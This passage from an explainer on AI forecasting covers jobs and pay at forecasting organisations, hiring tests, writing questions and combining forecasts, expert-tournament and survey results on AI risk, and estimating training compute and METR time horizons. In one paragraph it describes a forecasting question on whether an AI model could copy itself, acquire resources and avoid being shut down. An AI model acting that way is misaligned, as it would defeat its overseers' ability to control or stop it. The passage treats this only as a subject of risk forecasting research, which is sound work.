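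Someone who followed this advice could spend five years on a doctorate that AI Impacts and Metaculus, two of the employers the review recommends, do not ask for. The advice fits some AI forecasting jobs better than others, largely because the review is not mainly about AI. Research analysts at the Forecasting Research Institute help design and run experiments, so training in psychology would be useful there, and a government background would presumably help at the British AI Security Institute.

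Education can still matter when an employer has no formal requirement for it. Epoch AI's demand for previous research experience favours people who have been to graduate school, where many people first do research. At the AI Futures Project, the researchers Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead both studied at prestigious universities. Dean has a master's degree in computer science from Harvard, and Halstead is finishing a mathematics degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Halstead started the job before graduating, but few applicants attend such a university.

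### Pay and conditions

Most full-time salaries in the table start between $70,000 and $120,000. The top of a range can overstate what a new hire is likely to earn. The Forecasting Research Institute's $130,000 maximum covers two grades, and its longer advert for research analysts alone has a maximum of $100,000. Metaculus expects to make most offers for its newer analyst post in the lower half of the range, between $90,000 and $115,000.

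Epoch AI's pay has risen since 2022, when it offered researchers $60,000 to $80,000. It later offered $60,000 to $70,000 for the data analyst post, about $100,000 for the consultations job in 2025 and up to $250,000 for researchers in 2026. The two researcher ranges are not directly comparable, because the 2022 range included beginners and the 2026 range includes senior staff, but the lowest salary in the 2026 advert is still higher than the highest in the 2022 one.

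The AI Futures Project's salaries are high for a non-profit with at most ten employees. The $150,000 to $200,000 range is for someone in mid-career, and the jobs are on the east and west coasts of the United States, where housing is expensive. Pay in its general expression of interest starts at $120,000, the top of AI Impacts' range. Pay is also fairly high at Forethought, a non-profit that studies how the world might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Forethought's *(Senior) Research Fellow* offered £80,000 to £105,000 for research fellows in Britain and £130,000 to £150,000 for senior ones. Forethought's work overlaps with forecasting but includes much more open-ended research, and senior fellows must choose their own direction with little guidance.

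The part-time jobs pay much less. A content editor working 40 hours a week all year at the starting rate of $20 an hour would make $41,600, well under the lowest salary for a research analyst. But the institute expects editors to be available for at least 10 hours a week, and 10 hours at that rate pays $200. Editors are contractors, and the advert does not list the health insurance and paid leave that the institute offers salaried staff.

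Many of these jobs are remote, and a salary of $100,000, which is modest for a researcher in San Francisco, is very high in much of the world. Working hours still limit the choice of country. Research analysts at the Forecasting Research Institute have to be available from 11am to 3pm New York time, which is late afternoon and early evening in London but runs past midnight in Delhi. In 2022 Metaculus preferred analysts who could be in London or New York, but its newer analyst job is fully remote.

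### From application to offer

The Forecasting Research Institute has published the most detail about how it chooses people. A successful candidate for research analyst typically submits an application with a one-hour work test, completes a paid ten-hour test and then has three 45-minute interviews. The tests and interviews take 13 and a quarter hours, not counting the application form. Candidates for the strategy fellowship do a paid trial of 5 to 10 hours, mostly writing, and then have three or four interviews. Candidates for content editor do a ten-hour test but have only one interview.

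A written application mainly shows what someone has already done. An employer can read an applicant's published dataset or analysis and judge its quality, which puts people at a disadvantage if they have had no time to publish or their best work is confidential. Epoch AI tells applicants not to send a cover letter, a photograph or personal details such as their age or marital status. This reduces the influence of things that have no bearing on the work, but applicants with a well-known previous employer still have an advantage.

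The one-hour test assesses all candidates on the same terms. It can show whether they write clearly under time pressure and notice what a question leaves out. Time pressure is part of the job for Epoch AI's consultants, for example, who often have less than a day to answer a client. An hour is too short to show whether someone can find obscure data or will persist with a problem after the first approach fails. A language model can also now write a respectable answer to many short tests. The institute's adverts contain no rule about using one, so it is unclear how much of an answer is the candidate's own work.

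Employers have a financial reason to put the short test first. AI Impacts received more than 250 applications when hiring in 2022. Giving 250 people a ten-hour trial at $20 an hour would cost an employer $50,000, excluding the cost of marking. If a short test reduced the number to 20, the trials would cost $4,000.

The longer trial is the closest to the actual job. A candidate might have to find sources, choose a method and write up the result without supervision, which is a fair sample of remote research. When Epoch hired its data analyst, it also based the exact salary partly on the candidate's performance in the trial. Employers still learn little from ten hours of work about how someone will get on with colleagues over a year, or whether they will keep a dataset up to date once the work becomes boring. Candidates with a full-time job or small children may also struggle to find the time,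 even if the employer pays for it. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Student Research Assistant*, a job of about 10 hours a week, the trial is about as long as a normal week's work.

In an interview, an employer can change one of the candidate's assumptions and see whether the candidate adjusts the estimate sensibly. Interviewers can also ask about parts of the written test that seemed weak, to help check whether the candidate understood them. But they may prefer someone who talks confidently, and overconfidence is one of the faults a forecasting employer most needs to avoid.

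None of these stages can measure how accurate a candidate's forecasts are, because hiring ends before most interesting questions resolve. An employer could partly get round this by asking about obscure but known quantities. It might ask for 20 ranges, each of which the candidate is 90% sure contains the true value. A well-calibrated person would be right about 18 times, and someone who was right only 10 times would clearly be overconfident. But a mildly overconfident person, whose ranges contain the true value 80% of the time, would average 16, and luck can easily move a score by two. The exercise would also test estimation rather than foresight. A long public record is therefore the only direct evidence of accuracy available when hiring, and most of these employers treat it as optional.

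### How people got in

Vacancies are scarce. Epoch AI currently lists four specific posts, one for researchers and the others for a software engineer, a video producer and a head of design. Some openings are only invitations to express interest. Epoch AI does not regularly read the expressions of interest it receives, though it will contact someone if a suitable job appears. AI Impacts warns that it may not reply to applications for a long time.

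Publishing useful work about an employer's subject is one way to be noticed. In *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, an independent statistical consultant announced a move to Epoch AI as a senior researcher, starting on 25 May 2026. The consultant had written several blog posts about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, and the new job includes managing that index. The consultant had become more interested in AI progress over the previous year and thought the earlier posts made the move rather predictable. Similarly, Daniel Kokotajlo's blog forecast led to his job at OpenAI. Both had published work that an employer could judge in advance, but there is no way of knowing how many people have done the same and never received an offer.

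People also find these jobs through the effective altruism community, where many of the employers advertise. Dan Schwarz, who later co-founded FutureSearch, became Metaculus's chief technology officer in 2022. He wrote in *Metaculus has new software roles* (dschwarz, 2022) that he had got the job partly because of an earlier hiring post, and that the company now had junior as well as senior vacancies. His was a software job, so his case is better evidence of how Metaculus found staff than of how people become forecasters. Forethought also recruits through personal networks. It offered £10,000 to anyone who recommended a senior research fellow it went on to hire and would not otherwise have found, and £5,000 for a research fellow.

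Some people leave academic research to do this work. Jaime Sevilla was a PhD student before he founded Epoch AI, according to Catalyze Impact's notice for an event about his decision to leave academia, *Q&A with Jaime Sevilla on founding Epoch AI*. There were few such jobs to apply for at the time, so he had to create his own.

Newcomers can now gain experience through fellowships. Before joining the AI Futures Project, Dean and Halstead were both AI Policy Fellows at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. Halstead had also been through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He now specialises in forecasting AI capabilities, and Dean in forecasting the production and use of AI chips. Their colleague Eli Lifland has an outstanding tournament record, but he had also worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant, and helped to create a software tool for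 testing how easily language models are fooled by altered text.

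## Writing questions and collecting other people's forecasts

A badly written forecasting question wastes the work of everyone who answers it. Staff at Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute write questions all year round, usually following the same steps. They identify the decision the forecast should inform, choose an event that bears on it, and set the wording, the deadline, the source that will determine the answer, and the rules for ambiguous cases. Then they recruit forecasters, collect their estimates and reasons, and combine the estimates into one figure.

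### From a worry to a question

Some researchers expect AI systems to take over the work of improving AI, which could make progress much faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of forecasts about this. In conversation, people usually express the worry as "AI will soon do AI research", which nobody could resolve as a forecasting question without more precise wording.

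Suppose a government official is considering a rule that would make AI companies report how much of their research they have automated. She can start drafting it now or wait until 2029. To decide, she needs to know whether, by the end of 2028, AI systems will be able to carry out research projects largely unsupervised, so a forecast for 2060 would not help her.

A first attempt might be "Will AI do most of the research at a leading AI company by the end of 2028?" This has the right subject and a deadline, but "most" could refer to hours, projects or lines of code, and there is no specified source for the answer. A more precise second attempt is "Before 1 January 2029, will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind publicly report that AI systems wrote more than half of its code in any three-month period?" Anyone could look up the answer, but it could still mislead the official in two ways.

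The question could resolve "yes" without the event the writer is worried about happening. AI systems could write nearly all of a company's code while its staff still chose every experiment and interpreted every result. She asked about coding instead of research because code is easier to count.

The question could also resolve "no" when she ought to be worried, because the answer would depend on what companies choose to publish. A company that had automated most of its research might hide this from competitors, or publish a figure that does not fit the question's wording, such as the share of tasks automated.

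A better version relies on an outside test: "Before 1 January 2029, will METR or the British AI Security Institute publish a test in which an AI system completes at least half of ten or more AI research projects without human help?" METR is a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do. The rules below the question would deal with the awkward cases:

- Each project must have taken a skilled researcher at least 40 hours.
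- Reviewers who do not know which reports came from an AI system decide which projects are complete.
- Unreleased models count.
- Restarting a crashed computer is not human help, but suggesting the next experiment is.
- If neither organisation publishes a test of this kind, the question is void, so silence does not count as a "no".

Under the last rule, forecasters may waste hours on a question that ends up void. The official could avoid this by paying for the test herself.

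Question writers often settle for a measure that someone already publishes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts of when, by METR's measure, an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. METR regularly adds new models to its measurements, so the question should be easy to resolve. But software tasks are only part of research, and the official would have to judge how much she could infer from the answer about the rest.

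### Choosing between candidate questions

A writer can usually think of far more events than forecasters have time to consider. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a way to compare candidates before any of them resolves. Skilled forecasters give the probability of a distant outcome twice, once on the assumption that an earlier event happens and once on the assumption that it does not. The earlier event is worth asking about if it makes a large difference to the forecasts and brings the forecasters closer to agreement. The authors combine these two properties in an *evidence ratio*:

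evidence ratio = (difference between the average forecasts in the two cases) ÷ (average spread of individual forecasts within each case)

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far individual forecasts typically lie from their average. The full formula adds a small constant to the spread.

In one hypothetical example, the earlier event is an AI system scoring above 70% on a programming test by 2030, and the later event is world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045. The later event has a probability of 45% if AI reaches that score and 10% if it does not. If the standard deviation were 10 points in both cases, the ratio would be about 35 ÷ 10, or 3.5. If the earlier event were instead the Red Sox winning baseball's World Series, the forecast for growth would be 15% whether or not they won, so the ratio would be zero.

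A high ratio only shows that forecasters *expect* an event to be informative. If they all believe the same mistaken theory, they will agree closely about what the event would mean, and a poor question will get a high ratio. The ratio also ignores how likely the event is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would change many people's estimates of the risk of extinction, but it is so unlikely that they would almost certainly learn nothing from a question about it. Naval clashes in the South China Sea that kill a few people are much more likely, but they would barely change anyone's estimate. Karger and colleagues advise question writers to choose events that are reasonably likely and would also change people's minds.

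### Asking for estimates and reasons

Most large exercises recruit both subject experts and people with good forecasting records. People who have seen a colleague's estimate tend to stay close to it, so organisers can reduce copying by having everyone write down their own before discussion.

Organisers ask for reasons partly to catch misunderstandings. If a forecaster gives the official's question 90% and explains that programmers already use AI every day, the organiser knows this person has answered a different question. Reasons can also lead to new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). A staff member explained in the comments under *Introducing LEAP* that the organisers asked panelists to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a question for the next survey.

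The wording of a question can affect the answers even when every version seems clear. The best-known evidence comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, it asked some of its 2,778 participants when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should have been similar, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

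The size of the gap surprised the researchers who ran the survey. One possible cause is that people who got the occupation version had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and so were thinking of specific obstacles. Quoting only the 2047 date leaves out the answers to the occupation version.

AI Impacts found a similar problem in answers to its questions about extinction. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. When AI Impacts asked other researchers about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first.

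The format of the answer also affects forecasts, especially for small probabilities. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public, people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median answer of 5%. Those asked to answer as "1 in" some number, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. A commenter on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* asked whether experts' high estimates of AI risk might also result from asking for percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect on experts and superforecasters should be smaller, because most of the experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters were more used to probabilities. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that even a much smaller effect could change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

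### Combining the estimates

Suppose three forecasters answer the official's question with 10%, 20% and 60%. The *mean* of their answers is 30%, the *median* (the middle answer) is 20%, and the *geometric mean of odds* is about 26%.

To use the third method, the organiser converts each probability into odds by dividing it by the probability that the event will not happen. The odds are 0.1 ÷ 0.9, 0.2 ÷ 0.8 and 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.11, 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying them gives about 0.042, and the cube root of that is about 0.35. The organiser converts this back into a probability by dividing 0.35 by 1.35, which gives 26%.

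The table shows what happens to the three results when some forecasts are extreme.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 60% | 30% | 20% | 26% |
| 0.1%, 20%, 60% | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Nine forecasts of 0.1% and one of 30% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.18% |

The mean makes sense when one forecaster may be right and the others wrong, and nobody can tell which. If each of the three is equally likely to be right, the probability is exactly 30%. The mean also reflects a minority's warning. In the last row, one worried person accounts for nearly all of the result. That helps if the person knows something the others don't, but it also means that a misplaced decimal point in one forecast could distort the result.

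The median is safer for a large panel in which some people answer carelessly, since a few wild answers barely move it. But it can also hide a serious disagreement. If the forecaster at 60% found strong new evidence and moved to 99%, the median would still be 20%.

The geometric mean of odds works well for a small group of careful forecasters, particularly for rare events, because it treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% as large. But it is sensitive to overconfidence. In the second row, a single forecast of 0.1% lowers the result from 26% to 7%, and a forecast of exactly zero would make it zero.

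All three methods can be too cautious when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people would both call an event 50% likely with no information. Each then finds an independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Someone who knew both pieces would multiply odds of 7 to 3 by odds of 7 to 3 and arrive at 84%, but all three methods give 70%. Some organisers therefore push the combined forecast away from 50%, which is called *extremising*. This is riskier for questions about AI, because many forecasters have read the same reports, and extremising would count that shared evidence twice.

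Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament, tried several ways of doing it. According to *Research Summary Prediction Polling*, the best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts across 200 questions, and it was 60% better than the average solo forecaster.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. The institute reported 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in a post written with Bridget Williams, but 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in one written with Rose Hadshar.

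The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then joined teams that mixed the two. In the last stage, they saw another mixed team's forecasts and arguments and could revise their own. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill with probabilities would help the two groups agree.

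Paying participants for accuracy was difficult, since nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the money instead rewarded participants for predicting events that might come before a disaster, such as a small pandemic, or for writing arguments that persuaded others. Participants could also earn it by guessing each other's forecasts, a method known as *reciprocal scoring*.

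In reciprocal scoring, each team predicts the median forecast of another team of skilled forecasters. The organisers can score these predictions within days, even if the question is about 2100. The theory is that careful people will mostly reach similar conclusions, so the best way to predict the other team's answer is to work out the true one. This fails if both teams share the same misconception. In their earlier proposal, Karger and colleagues also wanted to reward persuasive arguments only when they made readers' forecasts more accurate, which organisers can check only after a question has resolved.

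The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Experts gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%.

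*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group moved the other's views much on AI or anything else, despite four months of discussion and payments for good arguments. The organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them kept their forecasts.

Several participants blamed the format. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one wrote that a single pandemic forecast had taken about 90 minutes. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then this participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on notes. The participant's teammates were about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought 59 questions were too many to argue about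 properly. He had not noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with.

The institute later ran a smaller study that makes the format a less convincing explanation. It recruited 22 people from opposite ends of the AI debate. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and by the end they mostly understood each other's arguments, according to the institute's research director in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. They still hardly converged. However, people chosen for their opposing views may be harder to persuade than a typical tournament participant.

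Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and done so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This is weak evidence, because someone who sincerely thinks that only much more powerful AI will be dangerous would forecast the same way. The worried participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be, which suggests some error in their judgment, at least about their fellow participants.

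### How accurate the tournament forecasts were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the AI results that occurred. MATH is a benchmark of mathematics, MMLU of general knowledge, and QuALITY of understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
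|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. The same general improvement in language models probably contributed to all four results, so they are not fully independent. This makes them weaker evidence that experts will also forecast AI better than superforecasters in future.

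Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

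However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. A client with a short-term question about something that changes steadily might therefore get an equally good answer, for much less money, by extending the trend.

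The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust. If the participants with the most accurate short-term forecasts had all agreed about the risk of extinction, their view would have been some guide. But the correlations between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 to question the same people repeatedly over three years, whereas a single tournament records what people thought in one summer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents it as a response to the lack of systematic work on what experts and the public believe about AI. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers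 and people who work in the AI industry. Some of the policy researchers come from Epoch AI, so the panel partly measures the views of other professional AI forecasters.

The eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered artificial general intelligence. To qualify, a commercially available AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that such a system existed. If this happens, the median expert forecast is 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast is 2047.

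News reports can shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050" and leave out the condition that AGI arrives this century. For a single person with the median expert's views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%. The experts' median date for a 75% chance was 2065, under the same condition, which would make the overall chance 60% by then. The overall chance would reach 50% between those dates, perhaps around 2057. This conversion is rough because the 80% and the dates are medians that may come from different people.

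Between 2025 and 2026, the panelists raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040. They rated the impact on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology as important as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both years, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Because these are the same people, the institute can rule out a change in the panel's membership as the cause.

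Some of the forecasts may still be too cautious. In the same survey, panelists forecast the length of the longest software task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth the panel expected by December had already happened.

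An early survey of the panel also led to a misleading headline, although its question was reasonable. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who forecasts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win the election. The institute changed the wording in its report and announcement. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

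### Who chooses to take part

People who agree to spend months forecasting human extinction may think differently from colleagues who decline. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%). A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the experts who took part were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. If so, some of the difference between the two groups came from recruitment rather than expertise.

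The institute warns in its report that its experts were not a representative sample, but this warning is easily lost when people quote the results. LEAP draws on a wider range of professions, and forecasts seem to differ little between them. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The panel may still be unrepresentative, because everyone on it agreed to fill in regular surveys about AI.

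AI Impacts reduces the problem by inviting everyone who has published at certain leading machine-learning conferences, so it knows whom its respondents are supposed to represent. But most invitees do not reply. In 2022, 738 people took part, about 17% of those invited.

The accuracy results are a better reply to the objection about self-selection, at least for short-term forecasts. The experts underestimated AI progress, whereas people who joined because AI excited or frightened them would be expected to overestimate it. No such check exists for the experts' forecasts of extinction, so self-selection remains a serious objection to those.

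### Whether the questions that resolve are the ones that matter

Critics also complain that the need for a clear answer pushes question writers towards trivial subjects. A question about a benchmark score can be settled clearly within a year or two, unlike one about whether humanity will lose control of AI. Karger and colleagues accept that rigour and relevance conflict, and recommend asking a mixture of questions and using early events as signs of where the world is heading.

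The study of 22 people with opposing views tested whether such early signs could resolve their disagreement about AI risk. Participants considered events that might happen by 2030 and said how each would change their minds. The two groups started about 25 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to the best single question to narrow that gap by only about one point.

One of the questions was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that a "yes" would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought a "yes" had only about a 1% chance. To be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point after a "no". They could be underestimating the chance of a "yes", and the question would then be much more informative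 than they expected.

The study did clarify what the groups disagreed about. The sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100 at 90%, and the worried group put it at 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30%, close to the other group's 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, but also the loss of half the world's population together with a large fall in human wellbeing. Much of the dispute was therefore about when AI would become dangerous, and forecasts of benchmark scores in the next few years will not settle that.

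The objection is much weaker for decisions that depend on the next few years. The official with the reporting rule needs to know what AI systems will be able to do by the end of 2028, and a well-designed test can measure that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later LEAP survey that included a question about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. That question can be resolved, and the answer matters directly to AI companies and their investors.

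The next substantial evidence on longer-term risks will come in 2030, when another group of the tournament's questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, although only five domain experts answered. The institute will also be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on extinction from those who don't.

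## Measuring trends and extending them

Trend researchers forecast a quantity by measuring how it has changed and assuming it will keep changing in much the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, individual participants did no better than this simple method on the questions that had resolved. Most of the work is measurement. A researcher defines the quantity, gathers cases, estimates what developers have kept secret, fits a line, and works out how far to trust it before extending it.

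### Building a dataset

One of the most useful series is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers have to decide which operations to count, because developers run smaller experiments before the main training run and often train the model further afterwards by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. If a researcher counted only the main run for older models but everything for newer ones, the chart would overstate the growth in training compute.

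The trend also depends on which models are included. A forecaster who wants to know what the leading companies will build in two years needs the largest models of each period, because small models from university laboratories would pull the trend line down and could change its slope.

Most figures come from technical papers and company statements. Epoch AI released its first dataset with an interactive chart so that other researchers could explore the trends. Careful researchers record the source of each number and whether the developer stated it or they estimated it. Companies with the strongest models have the most to hide from competitors, so the data points that matter most to a forecast are often estimates.

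### Estimating training compute in two ways

Suppose a company announces a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The usual approximation is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

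The company has also said that it used 16,000 chips for 65 days. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 65 days is about 5.6 million seconds. Chips never reach their maximum speed for long, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. If they manage 40% of it, the calculation is:

training compute = 16,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 40% × 5.6 million seconds = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

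The agreement is a useful check because the two calculations share no inputs. A misprint in the number of tokens would change the first result but not the second. The check can also expose a wrong assumption about the model's design. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If this one used 40 billion of its 400 billion, the correct estimate from model size would be 3.6 × 10²⁴, a tenth of the first estimate and far below the hardware estimate. The researcher would then go back to the company's statements to find out what the rest of the chip time was used for.

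Agreement is weaker evidence when the researcher had to guess the 40%, because they may be tempted to pick a value that makes the results match. Values from 30% to 50% give hardware estimates from 2.7 to 4.5 × 10²⁵, and the dataset should include that range. Both methods would also miss a second training run that the company never mentioned.

Researchers usually plot such estimates on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the chart multiply the value by the same factor, so steady exponential growth looks like a straight line. If the largest training run grew from 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in three years, it grew 36-fold, or about 3.3-fold a year, and doubled roughly every seven months. A real fit uses all the data points, and its error range should reflect both their scatter around the line and the uncertainty in each estimate.

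### How METR measures a time horizon

Training compute is an input to AI development. For what the resulting models can do, the best-known series is the time horizon published by METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives AI models the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's results:

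chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ *h*)^β)

Task length is measured in human working time. When it equals *h*, the model's chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took the values from METR's data file in October. Those two values imply a β of about 0.6, a slope so gentle that doubling the task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 40%. The gentle slope also makes the horizon hard to estimate precisely. If the model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 55%, with the same β, its 50% horizon would be nearly 17 hours.

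The measure is easy to misread. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours, and AI models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the measure's main creators complained that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

### Projecting a year ahead

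In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its series with a larger set of tasks. The new estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729. METR also gave three doubling times, for different starting points in the series. To project a year ahead, the forecaster divides 365 days by the doubling time and doubles the starting value that many times. With a doubling time of 88.6 days, the value doubles 4.1 times in a year, which multiplies 320 minutes by 17.4 to give about 93 hours.

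| Start of the series | Doubling time | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 | Range from the starting value's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 10–44 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 20–84 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 49–211 hours |

The choice of time window changes the central estimate nearly fivefold. A long window contains more models, so one odd result matters less, but it gives weight to 2019, when language models could barely write a working program. A window that starts in 2024 fits current conditions better but contains few models. METR gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but none for the doubling time since 2024.

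The doubling time also depends on which tasks are used. With METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the trend line became steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is more reassuring about the slope. This reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, including on failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had used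 more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would bias the slope.

Another statistical problem is that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks took people with how hard they were for 26 AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the rapid growth since 2024 may come from using human time as the unit. If so, the 93-hour projection is too high.

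### What METR measured next

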